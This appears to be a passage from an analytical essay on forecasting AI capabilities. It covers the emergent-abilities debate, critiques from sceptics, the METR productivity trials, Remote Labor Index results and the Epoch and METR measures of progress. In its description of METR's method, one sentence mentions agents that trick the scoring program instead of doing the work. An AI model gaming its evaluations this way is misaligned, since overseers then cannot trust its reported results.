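Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has 30 parts, and a test gives credit only if all of them are right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of a fully correct answer is p^30.

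| Accuracy on each part | Chance that all 30 parts are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

As a model improves steadily on each part, its test score barely changes while its accuracy per part rises from 80% to 90%, then jumps from 4% to 74% as that accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will probably score zero on a hundred questions and look as if it can't do the task at all.

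Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern fitted GPT-3's arithmetic well. When they took the same answers and counted wrong digits instead of wrong sums, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models got some sums entirely right. Many of the claimed abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and more than 92% of those cases appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

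Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went beyond the evidence when it suggested that the result might put worries about unpredictable new abilities "to bed".

### What the scoring argument leaves standing

People who use AI usually need the whole answer to be right. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A model that improves from 4% to 74% on complete answers goes from useless to useful for that job, even if its accuracy on each part rose smoothly. Roughly the same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that has to get 30 steps right in a row, although an agent that notices its mistakes can do better than the table's figures.

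A smooth curve is also much easier to find afterwards than to use beforehand. To predict a jump, a forecaster would need to know how accurate small models are on each part of the answer, how many parts there are, and how fast accuracy will rise. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six of their tasks was improving in small models while the scores stayed flat, but they noted that they could not predict from this when the scores would rise sharply. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 were in a worse position, since they were predicting from published scores on MATH, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

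Some jumps remain even under scoring that gives partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored MMLU and a second exam benchmark, C-Eval, using the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only after the loss fell below a certain level. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of scoring explains some of the reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. The mirage argument is therefore strong for long arithmetic but weaker as a general account.

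*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes another explanation, from Lu and colleagues. They attribute the abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Even if they are right, a user who supplies the examples still gets the ability.

### Attempts to predict abilities since 2024

According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because a forecaster has to predict the probability that a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model might raise its probability for the right answer from 20% to 30% and still get the question wrong, because its probability for one of the wrong options has risen to 35%.

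In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance improved smoothly as loss fell. It did on 18 of them (39%). On the others it jumped, fell, rose and fell again, or showed no clear pattern. The results also depended on details of the experimental set-up. On one test of common sense, performance followed a clear trend in one group's experiments and fluctuated in another's, partly because the two groups had offered different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might overcome these problems.

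*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple laws under controlled conditions. But developers also train their models further after the main run, which can bring out hidden abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computing power can perform very differently.

The most promising method comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). It is designed for tests on which every small model scores about zero, so forecasters have no trend to extend. The researchers show a model part of a worked solution, without the final answer, and record how often it finishes the problem correctly. With enough help, even weak models sometimes succeed. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers can therefore fit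 one curve to both model size and amount of help, and use it to predict how well a large model should do without help.

On two mathematics tests and a set of very hard expert questions, this method reduced the typical forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one series of models, a version of the method predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within three points, using only models with a thousandth of its computing power or less. An ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points.

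If this holds up, many jumps of the kind that surprised people in 2022 should become predictable. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on models that already existed, and not yet on the long tasks that AI agents do. It needs either a worked solution or a stronger model to provide the hints, so it is of little use for problems that nobody has solved. Forecasting test scores also can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test.

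### "Stochastic parrots"

Other researchers doubted that the scores showed real abilities at all. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model strings together pieces of text according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

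They reasoned that language pairs form, such as sounds and letters, with meaning, and that a model trained only on text gets the form but never the things the words refer to. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to assuming that a fluent writer intends to say something. On this view, high scores on tests of understanding would show only that the tests were easy to pass without understanding. The researchers worried that the field was working to beat such tests and learning little about understanding.

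Part of this is a matter of definition. Samuel Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts that if meaning is a link between words and a world outside language, a system that handles only text cannot have it. But this implies nothing about how well the system will translate, summarise or answer questions, so no test score could refute the claim. By that definition, even a translation program with a rich internal picture of the world would lack meaning if it had built the picture from text. The claim also applies less neatly to GPT-4, which takes images as well as text and was trained partly on human ratings of its answers.

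Other parts were testable. Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place", and cited experiments in which scores fell once researchers removed accidental clues from the questions, such as a word that happened to appear more often in correct answers. Bowman objects that some of this evidence came from tests whose makers had chosen questions based on what other models could solve, which makes a low score hard to interpret. Later models also did much better on tests designed to exclude such clues. On one of these, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The claim that scores depend on accidental clues has therefore held up poorly as a general account, though it was often true of the models of 2019.

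They also wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes research that found organised computations inside language models, including some that track the state of a sum and some that work the same way in several languages. This counts against the claim that models stitch text together haphazardly, but it falls well short of showing that they understand the world as people do.

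The paper's warnings about harm have held up best. It predicted that people would trust fluent text too readily, that models would repeat prejudices from their training data, and that propagandists and students writing essays would use them to produce plausible text in bulk. Two years later, OpenAI listed bias, disinformation, over-reliance and privacy among the risks of GPT-4, and said that the model still made up facts. None of these warnings depended on models being incapable, since a model that writes better propaganda is more dangerous whether or not it understands what it writes.

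### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, made a different case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus that opens with a failed prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Marcus wrote that, as of March 2022, AI had not replaced any radiologists.

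Marcus's main argument was about scaling. He pointed out that scaling laws are observations rather than laws of nature, and might stop holding, as the long-standing trend in computer chips arguably had. He added that they measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that there were signs scaling had already begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. As an example of poor reasoning, he described a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, which GPT-3 continued by having the person drink it and die.

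Marcus concluded that AI needed to combine neural networks with the older approach of manipulating symbols by explicit rules. In a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, a program that used only rules had beaten the best neural network by three to one.

The claim about reasoning and common sense could be tested, and later results went against it. Less than four months after the essay, Minerva made the jump on MATH that forecasters had failed to predict. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, with these results.

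| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| ARC (school science) | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 92.0% |

GPT-4's GSM8K score is somewhat inflated, because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in the training data. Progress was also uneven. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth, but it did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on one school mathematics contest and no better on an English literature exam. The results show that the technology had not stalled, but OpenAI disclosed so little about how it built GPT-4 that nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from scale and how much from better methods.

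The record on truthfulness is more favourable to Marcus, who had said that larger models would not become trustworthy just by becoming more fluent. That was still a fair description in 2023, when GPT-4 invented facts and made errors in reasoning, and OpenAI told users to take great care with its output where reliability mattered. Truthfulness did improve with size on at least one test. The largest Gopher model did more than 20 percentage points better than chance on a test of truthful answers that smaller ones had failed. Wei used this result as an example of a sudden ability, and it came from the same DeepMind paper that Marcus had cited as evidence that the trend was faltering.

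The claim that AI was hitting a wall was harder to test, because Marcus wrote that it "may already be running into scaling limits" and gave no date or level of performance that would prove him wrong. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, a claim that a jump in benchmark scores cannot refute. His case for combining neural networks with symbols is also hard to judge. GPT-4 made its gains as a neural network that predicts tokens, but today's AI agents also run ordinary software, which works by manipulating symbols. Whether that counts as the combination Marcus wanted depends on how one defines it.

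### Underclaiming

Bowman's 2021 paper gave the name "underclaiming" to the opposite of hype, describing AI systems as less capable than they are. Bowman thought that researchers had begun doing this in reaction to exaggeration elsewhere. Bowman also criticizes the exaggeration. One example in the paper is a 2018 claim that machine translation had reached human quality, which Bowman says greatly overstated what the researchers had achieved.

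Much underclaiming comes from relying on results from old models. In 2017 two researchers showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could fool the best reading-comprehension systems. On one version of their test, the strongest system they studied scored 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer system scored 69, yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current AI. Bowman also sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference, and none of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019. Leaving out newer models could change the conclusion completely. On one test of common sense, BERT, from 2018, did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96%.

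Bowman saw two dangers in this. One is that a company that can see its system works will stop listening to critics who say the system understands nothing, and may then also ignore their warnings that it is biased. The other is that society will be unprepared. Governments and researchers need time to develop safeguards against powerful AI, and they are unlikely to start if experts keep telling them that the technology barely works. Bowman wrote this more than a year before the open letters of 2023 brought such worries to a wide public.

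Bowman gives examples of underclaiming but no evidence that it led any company or government to act differently, so the argument about consequences is plausible but unproven. Most forecasters in the forecasting contests underestimated language models, which fits the concern about preparation. However, the critics' doubts about robustness were better founded.

The paper proposes that anyone reporting an AI failure should say which model failed, whether better ones already exist, and whether someone designed the test to trick that kind of model. Bowman deliberately asks more of people who report failures than of people who report successes, because developers try to preserve what works from one generation of models to the next and to fix what doesn't. But buyers also need to know that a model that succeeds on a test may still fail when conditions change, which the rule doesn't address.

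## The case in 2025 that AI was slowing down or oversold

Sceptics had much better evidence in 2025 than Marcus had in 2022. In June, researchers at Apple reported that AI models failed completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles grew large enough. In July, METR found that AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers. OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 disappointed many people in August. In October, the best AI agent in a test on real freelance projects succeeded on 2.5% of them.

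People cited all of this as proof that AI was hype, but they were making three different claims. Some meant that AI systems lack the abilities their makers advertise. Others meant that the abilities exist but do not yet help anyone get more done. Still others meant that investors are paying more for shares in AI companies than future profits will justify. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, AI companies could be overvalued even if their systems work as advertised and help people get more done.

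### The disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using GPT-5 to talking with a PhD-level expert on any subject. Many users thought it only slightly better than the models they already had, and some wanted the previous model back. Commentators began asking whether making models larger had stopped bringing large gains.

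Part of the problem was GPT-5's name, which led people to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released other models since GPT-4, including o3 in April 2025, so much of the improvement had already reached users under different names. METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 210 days, the time horizon would have grown from o3's level to about two hours and ten minutes by August, when GPT-5 was released. So GPT-5 was on the long-run trend, though below the faster pace that some people had begun to expect.

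That was weak evidence of a slowdown even then, and progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made a more specific argument about ability in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which studied reasoning models, the kind that write out a long chain of working before they answer. The models might have seen the questions on mathematics tests during training, so high scores could not show whether this working was real problem-solving. The researchers noted that models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better, which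 suggests that some of the older questions had leaked into the training data.

They instead used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In another puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

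On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used less text. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. When the researchers put the full solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

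Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. It made three main objections.

- Some of the river puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, so the researchers had marked models as failing for not solving them.
- Large Tower of Hanoi puzzles need very long answers. Some models wrote that they understood the pattern and would stop there to keep the answer short.
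- The same models did very well on a 15-disk puzzle when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves. He ran too few trials to give reliable success rates.

The objection that some puzzle sizes were impossible to solve was correct. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes in a revised version, though they described the problem as a change in the puzzle's structure. The error weakens their conclusion only slightly, because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

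The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen first calculated that models would reach their token limit at about seven disks, then corrected this to 12 or 13 after readers pointed out a mistaken assumption. By his figures, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues add that models typically made their first wrong move on the eight-disk puzzle at around move 40, long before the limit could matter.

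Small random slips do not seem to explain the failures, although a long answer gives a model more chances to make one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost perfectly, while a model that slipped once every 40 moves on average would solve it less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves on the ten-disk puzzle but fewer than 50 on the 12-disk one. Its accuracy on each move therefore seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle, which should not happen if it was reliably following a method.

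Lawsen's program test is harder to interpret, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory. Shojaee and colleagues say they ruled out such tools on purpose, as a teacher might ban software from an exam on integration. That is reasonable for a study of unaided reasoning, but it makes the study a poor guide to AI agents, which routinely use tools.

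The study found a weakness in the models of early 2025 when they worked without tools. Later evidence counts against its broader suggestion that these models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a task that requires a very long series of exact steps. The models had software to check their work, which the Apple puzzles did not allow, but people doing this task would use that software too.

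### The programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran on real work. Most studies of AI and productivity in 2025 either asked people how much time they saved or gave them small invented tasks. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

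The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

This is stronger evidence than any survey, because chance decided which tasks got AI and the programmers were working on their own projects. But the trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the extra time taken ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their code extremely well, so they may have had the least to gain from help. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates what similar trials might find if their results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. It puts the chance that AI slows people down on average at 66% to 79%, and finds the trial compatible with large speed-ups as well as large slowdowns.

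METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
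| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. But METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

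Even a few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take an hour each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without. If the programmer leaves out the last one, the trial will show no speed-up, but AI would have cut the total for all ten tasks from 29 hours to 11. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the gain, and that AI was likely speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

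Two later studies support the same conclusion, though neither replaces the trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers published by METR (2026), the typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to two times as valuable. Both answers can be right because, as METR points out, people with AI take on different tasks. An analyst who now makes 20 charts in the time one used to take may have needed only three. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

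The other study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows that the newer model helped people more, but the pilot had no group working without AI, so it didn't measure how much either model helped compared with using none.

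The 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for current tools. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened remains more relevant, because it concerns people's judgement rather than a particular model. It is a good reason to discount a company's statement that its staff feel twice as productive.

### The Remote Labor Index

The freelance test went further than the others in measuring practical ability. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects included animated advertisements, architectural drawings, product designs, sound editing, web games and data analysis. Each came with the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from, and the finished work. The typical project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set was worth about $144,000.

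An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work by itself. Three human judges then compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. It earned $1,720 of the possible $144,000. GPT-5 produced acceptable work on 1.7%. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and damaged or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Another drew a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. The agents succeeded mostly at sound, images, writing and simple data graphics.

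Sceptics found this very persuasive because the result came from paid work and human judges. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* still reported that the figure had "barely moved" by mid-2026, though it changed a great deal after that.

| Agent | Published | Automation rate |
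|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The scores up to July come from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the last three come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) gives the July record as 16.1%, slightly above the leaderboard's figure. The number of projects the best agent completed acceptably rose from about six to about 99 in 13 months.

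Better models account for only part of that gain. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The testers had also given agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one. The higher scores are genuine, because someone hiring an agent could use the same set-up, but the increase since October 2025 reflects both better models and better working conditions. The higher spending limits also make the savings less certain, since $150 is not far below the $200 that the typical freelancer charged.

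The testers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that people passed. The AI judge missed some obvious faults. GPT-5.5 once submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

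The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, which may be harder for agents. But agents are unusually good at programming, and the index also leaves out back-end programming (work on the parts of a website or service that users do not see) because judges could not easily assess it on the testing platform. The share of all remote work that AI can do could therefore be higher or lower than the 41.3% score.

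The index also isn't a good guide to how long a task an agent can handle. Fable 5 and the other models tested in July did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A time horizon measured on programming tasks may therefore be of little use for judging what agents can do in design or music.

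### What a sceptic of 2025 should conclude

A sceptic who said in October 2025 that AI agents could not do most freelance projects was right, and in a narrow sense is still right, because Fable 5.2 fails 59% of them. Agents also disappoint in other practical tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

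It was a mistake to treat 2.5% as a sign that success was far away, because the index, like the arithmetic tests on which scores jumped, gives no credit for work that is nearly right. Fixing one common fault, such as damaged files, can therefore turn many failures into successes at once. Mazeika and colleagues had also reported progress that sceptics rarely quoted. When judges picked the better of two AI submissions, newer models generally beat older ones, even though almost all the submissions still failed.

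How far sceptics should change their minds depends on what they expected. If a sceptic gave a 5% chance that any agent would pass 40% by the end of 2026, and a more optimistic colleague gave 25%, the result favours the colleague's view by five to one. Sceptics who never stated a number can still write down how long they expect the remaining failures to last.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI will quickly change how businesses work. The strongest argument for the normal-technology view concerns that question, and it doesn't depend on AI being weak.

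### Why a better model can change little for years

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument with the history of earlier inventions. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to replace steam engines with electric motors and then rearrange their buildings, machines and workers around power that could go anywhere. In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan divides the corresponding path for AI into four stages.

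1. Researchers develop a method or ability, such as a language model that can write code.
2. Companies build it into a product, such as a code editor with AI in it.
3. Early adopters use the product, for example to make simple apps for themselves.
4. People and organisations adapt, changing what they do and how they are organised.

A benchmark measures only what a model can do, and each later stage of adoption has its own delays. Suppose a model could handle insurance claims perfectly tomorrow. A software company would still have to connect it to the insurer's records. The insurer would want to test it on old claims, decide who is liable for mistakes, and satisfy its regulator. It would reorganise its claims department only after that, and most of the savings would probably come from the reorganisation. A better model would shorten some of these steps but barely affect others, such as the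 regulator's decision. Benchmark scores can therefore rise very fast while the economy changes slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about speed can be judged separately from their conclusions about controlling AI and about policy. It depends mostly on whether AI can speed up the later stages too. AI agents can now write much of the software that turns a model into a product, and anyone with a phone can try a new model on the day it comes out. Electricity, by contrast, needed wires and new machines. But an agent cannot make a board of directors trust it sooner, and organisations have good reasons to go slowly where mistakes would be serious.

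*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. How fast a technology spreads in its early years does not settle how large its effects will eventually be. The essay also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The disagreement is therefore more about whether slow adoption tells us anything about AI's eventual effects than about the next few years, and the objection does not refute the normal-technology view as an argument about speed.

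### Business use, profit and revenue in 2026

The figures for 2026 mostly fit the view that adoption is slow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says technical progress is faster than many of the frameworks for adopting AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites US Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of businesses use AI and that the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, it is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

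Profits have changed even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had not grown while agents improved enormously. This is the sceptics' best evidence that AI is not yet very useful to most businesses.

But the figure counts companies, so it would stay at 37% even if each of them had gained ten times as much as the year before. Profit is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. If every accounting firm uses AI to work faster, competition may force them to lower their prices, and their clients will keep the benefit. McKinsey published the survey in August, so it cannot reflect the models released that autumn.

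Revenue grew much faster than the number of businesses using AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, over $5 billion that August and $14 billion in February 2026, according to its funding announcements. Its sales were multiplying in the same summer that GPT-5 disappointed people. Revenue can grow quickly while measured adoption grows slowly, because the Census figure counts a firm once whether it pays for two chatbot subscriptions or runs a thousand agents. A few heavy users, many of them programmers, can account for much of the spending.

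Customers who keep paying more for AI presumably think it helps them. This is only moderate evidence against the claim that AI is useless, since the programmers in METR's trial also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. Together, rising revenue, better results on freelance work and flat profits look more like a delay between ability and benefit than evidence that AI is useless. The normal-technology view predicts such a delay, but it also predicts that the delay will last for decades, which a year or two of data cannot test.

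### The fall in AI shares

AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). Some people took the fall as proof that AI had been hype all along.

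A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn for its owners, and that can change while the technology stays the same. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributes the drop on 5 November to worries about how companies would finance their spending, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. None of these worries is evidence that the models work less well than people had thought. Four days after the drop, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which nearly doubled the best score on the Remote Labor Index.

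A very useful product can still be a bad investment, so people can doubt that AI spending will pay off without doubting that AI is useful. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 for the weaker Fable 5.1. If competition keeps pushing prices down, customers may get most of the benefit and shareholders little. Similarly, internet companies' shares collapsed after March 2000 while the number of people online kept growing.

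Investors read adoption surveys, and some may have sold their shares because of them. If so, treating both the surveys and the fall in share prices as evidence about AI's usefulness counts the same evidence twice. The fall does support the claim that AI companies had been overvalued, but it shows only that investors changed their minds, and the lower November prices may have been the mistaken ones.

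Lower share prices could still slow later AI progress by making it harder for companies to raise money for chips and data centres. Evidence of such a slowdown would have to come from tests of the models themselves.

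## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 against a faster trend

AI systems improved about twice as fast after 2024 as before, so forecasts for 2025 and 2026 depended heavily on which pace the forecaster extended. People who extended the older pace usually expected too little progress, while those who expected growth to keep speeding up, including some company leaders, often expected it too soon. The evidence for the faster pace comes mostly from METR's time horizons and from an index of benchmark scores kept by Epoch AI. Forecasters now state many of their predictions using these two measures.

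### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

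The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, compared with two hours and 17 minutes at 50%, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025). This means it fails one in five tasks that would take a person 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times the 80% horizon, and the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length. GPT-5 should therefore succeed 20% of the time on tasks 5.5 times longer than its 50% horizon, which would take a person about 12 and a half hours, or a day and a half of work.

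The average also hides large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

The measure is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff, and the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

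### How Epoch AI joins many benchmarks

Benchmarks saturate within a few years, so no single one can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability grows. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below.

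The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both tests and their scores show how the tests differ in difficulty. The published index uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scores about 126.

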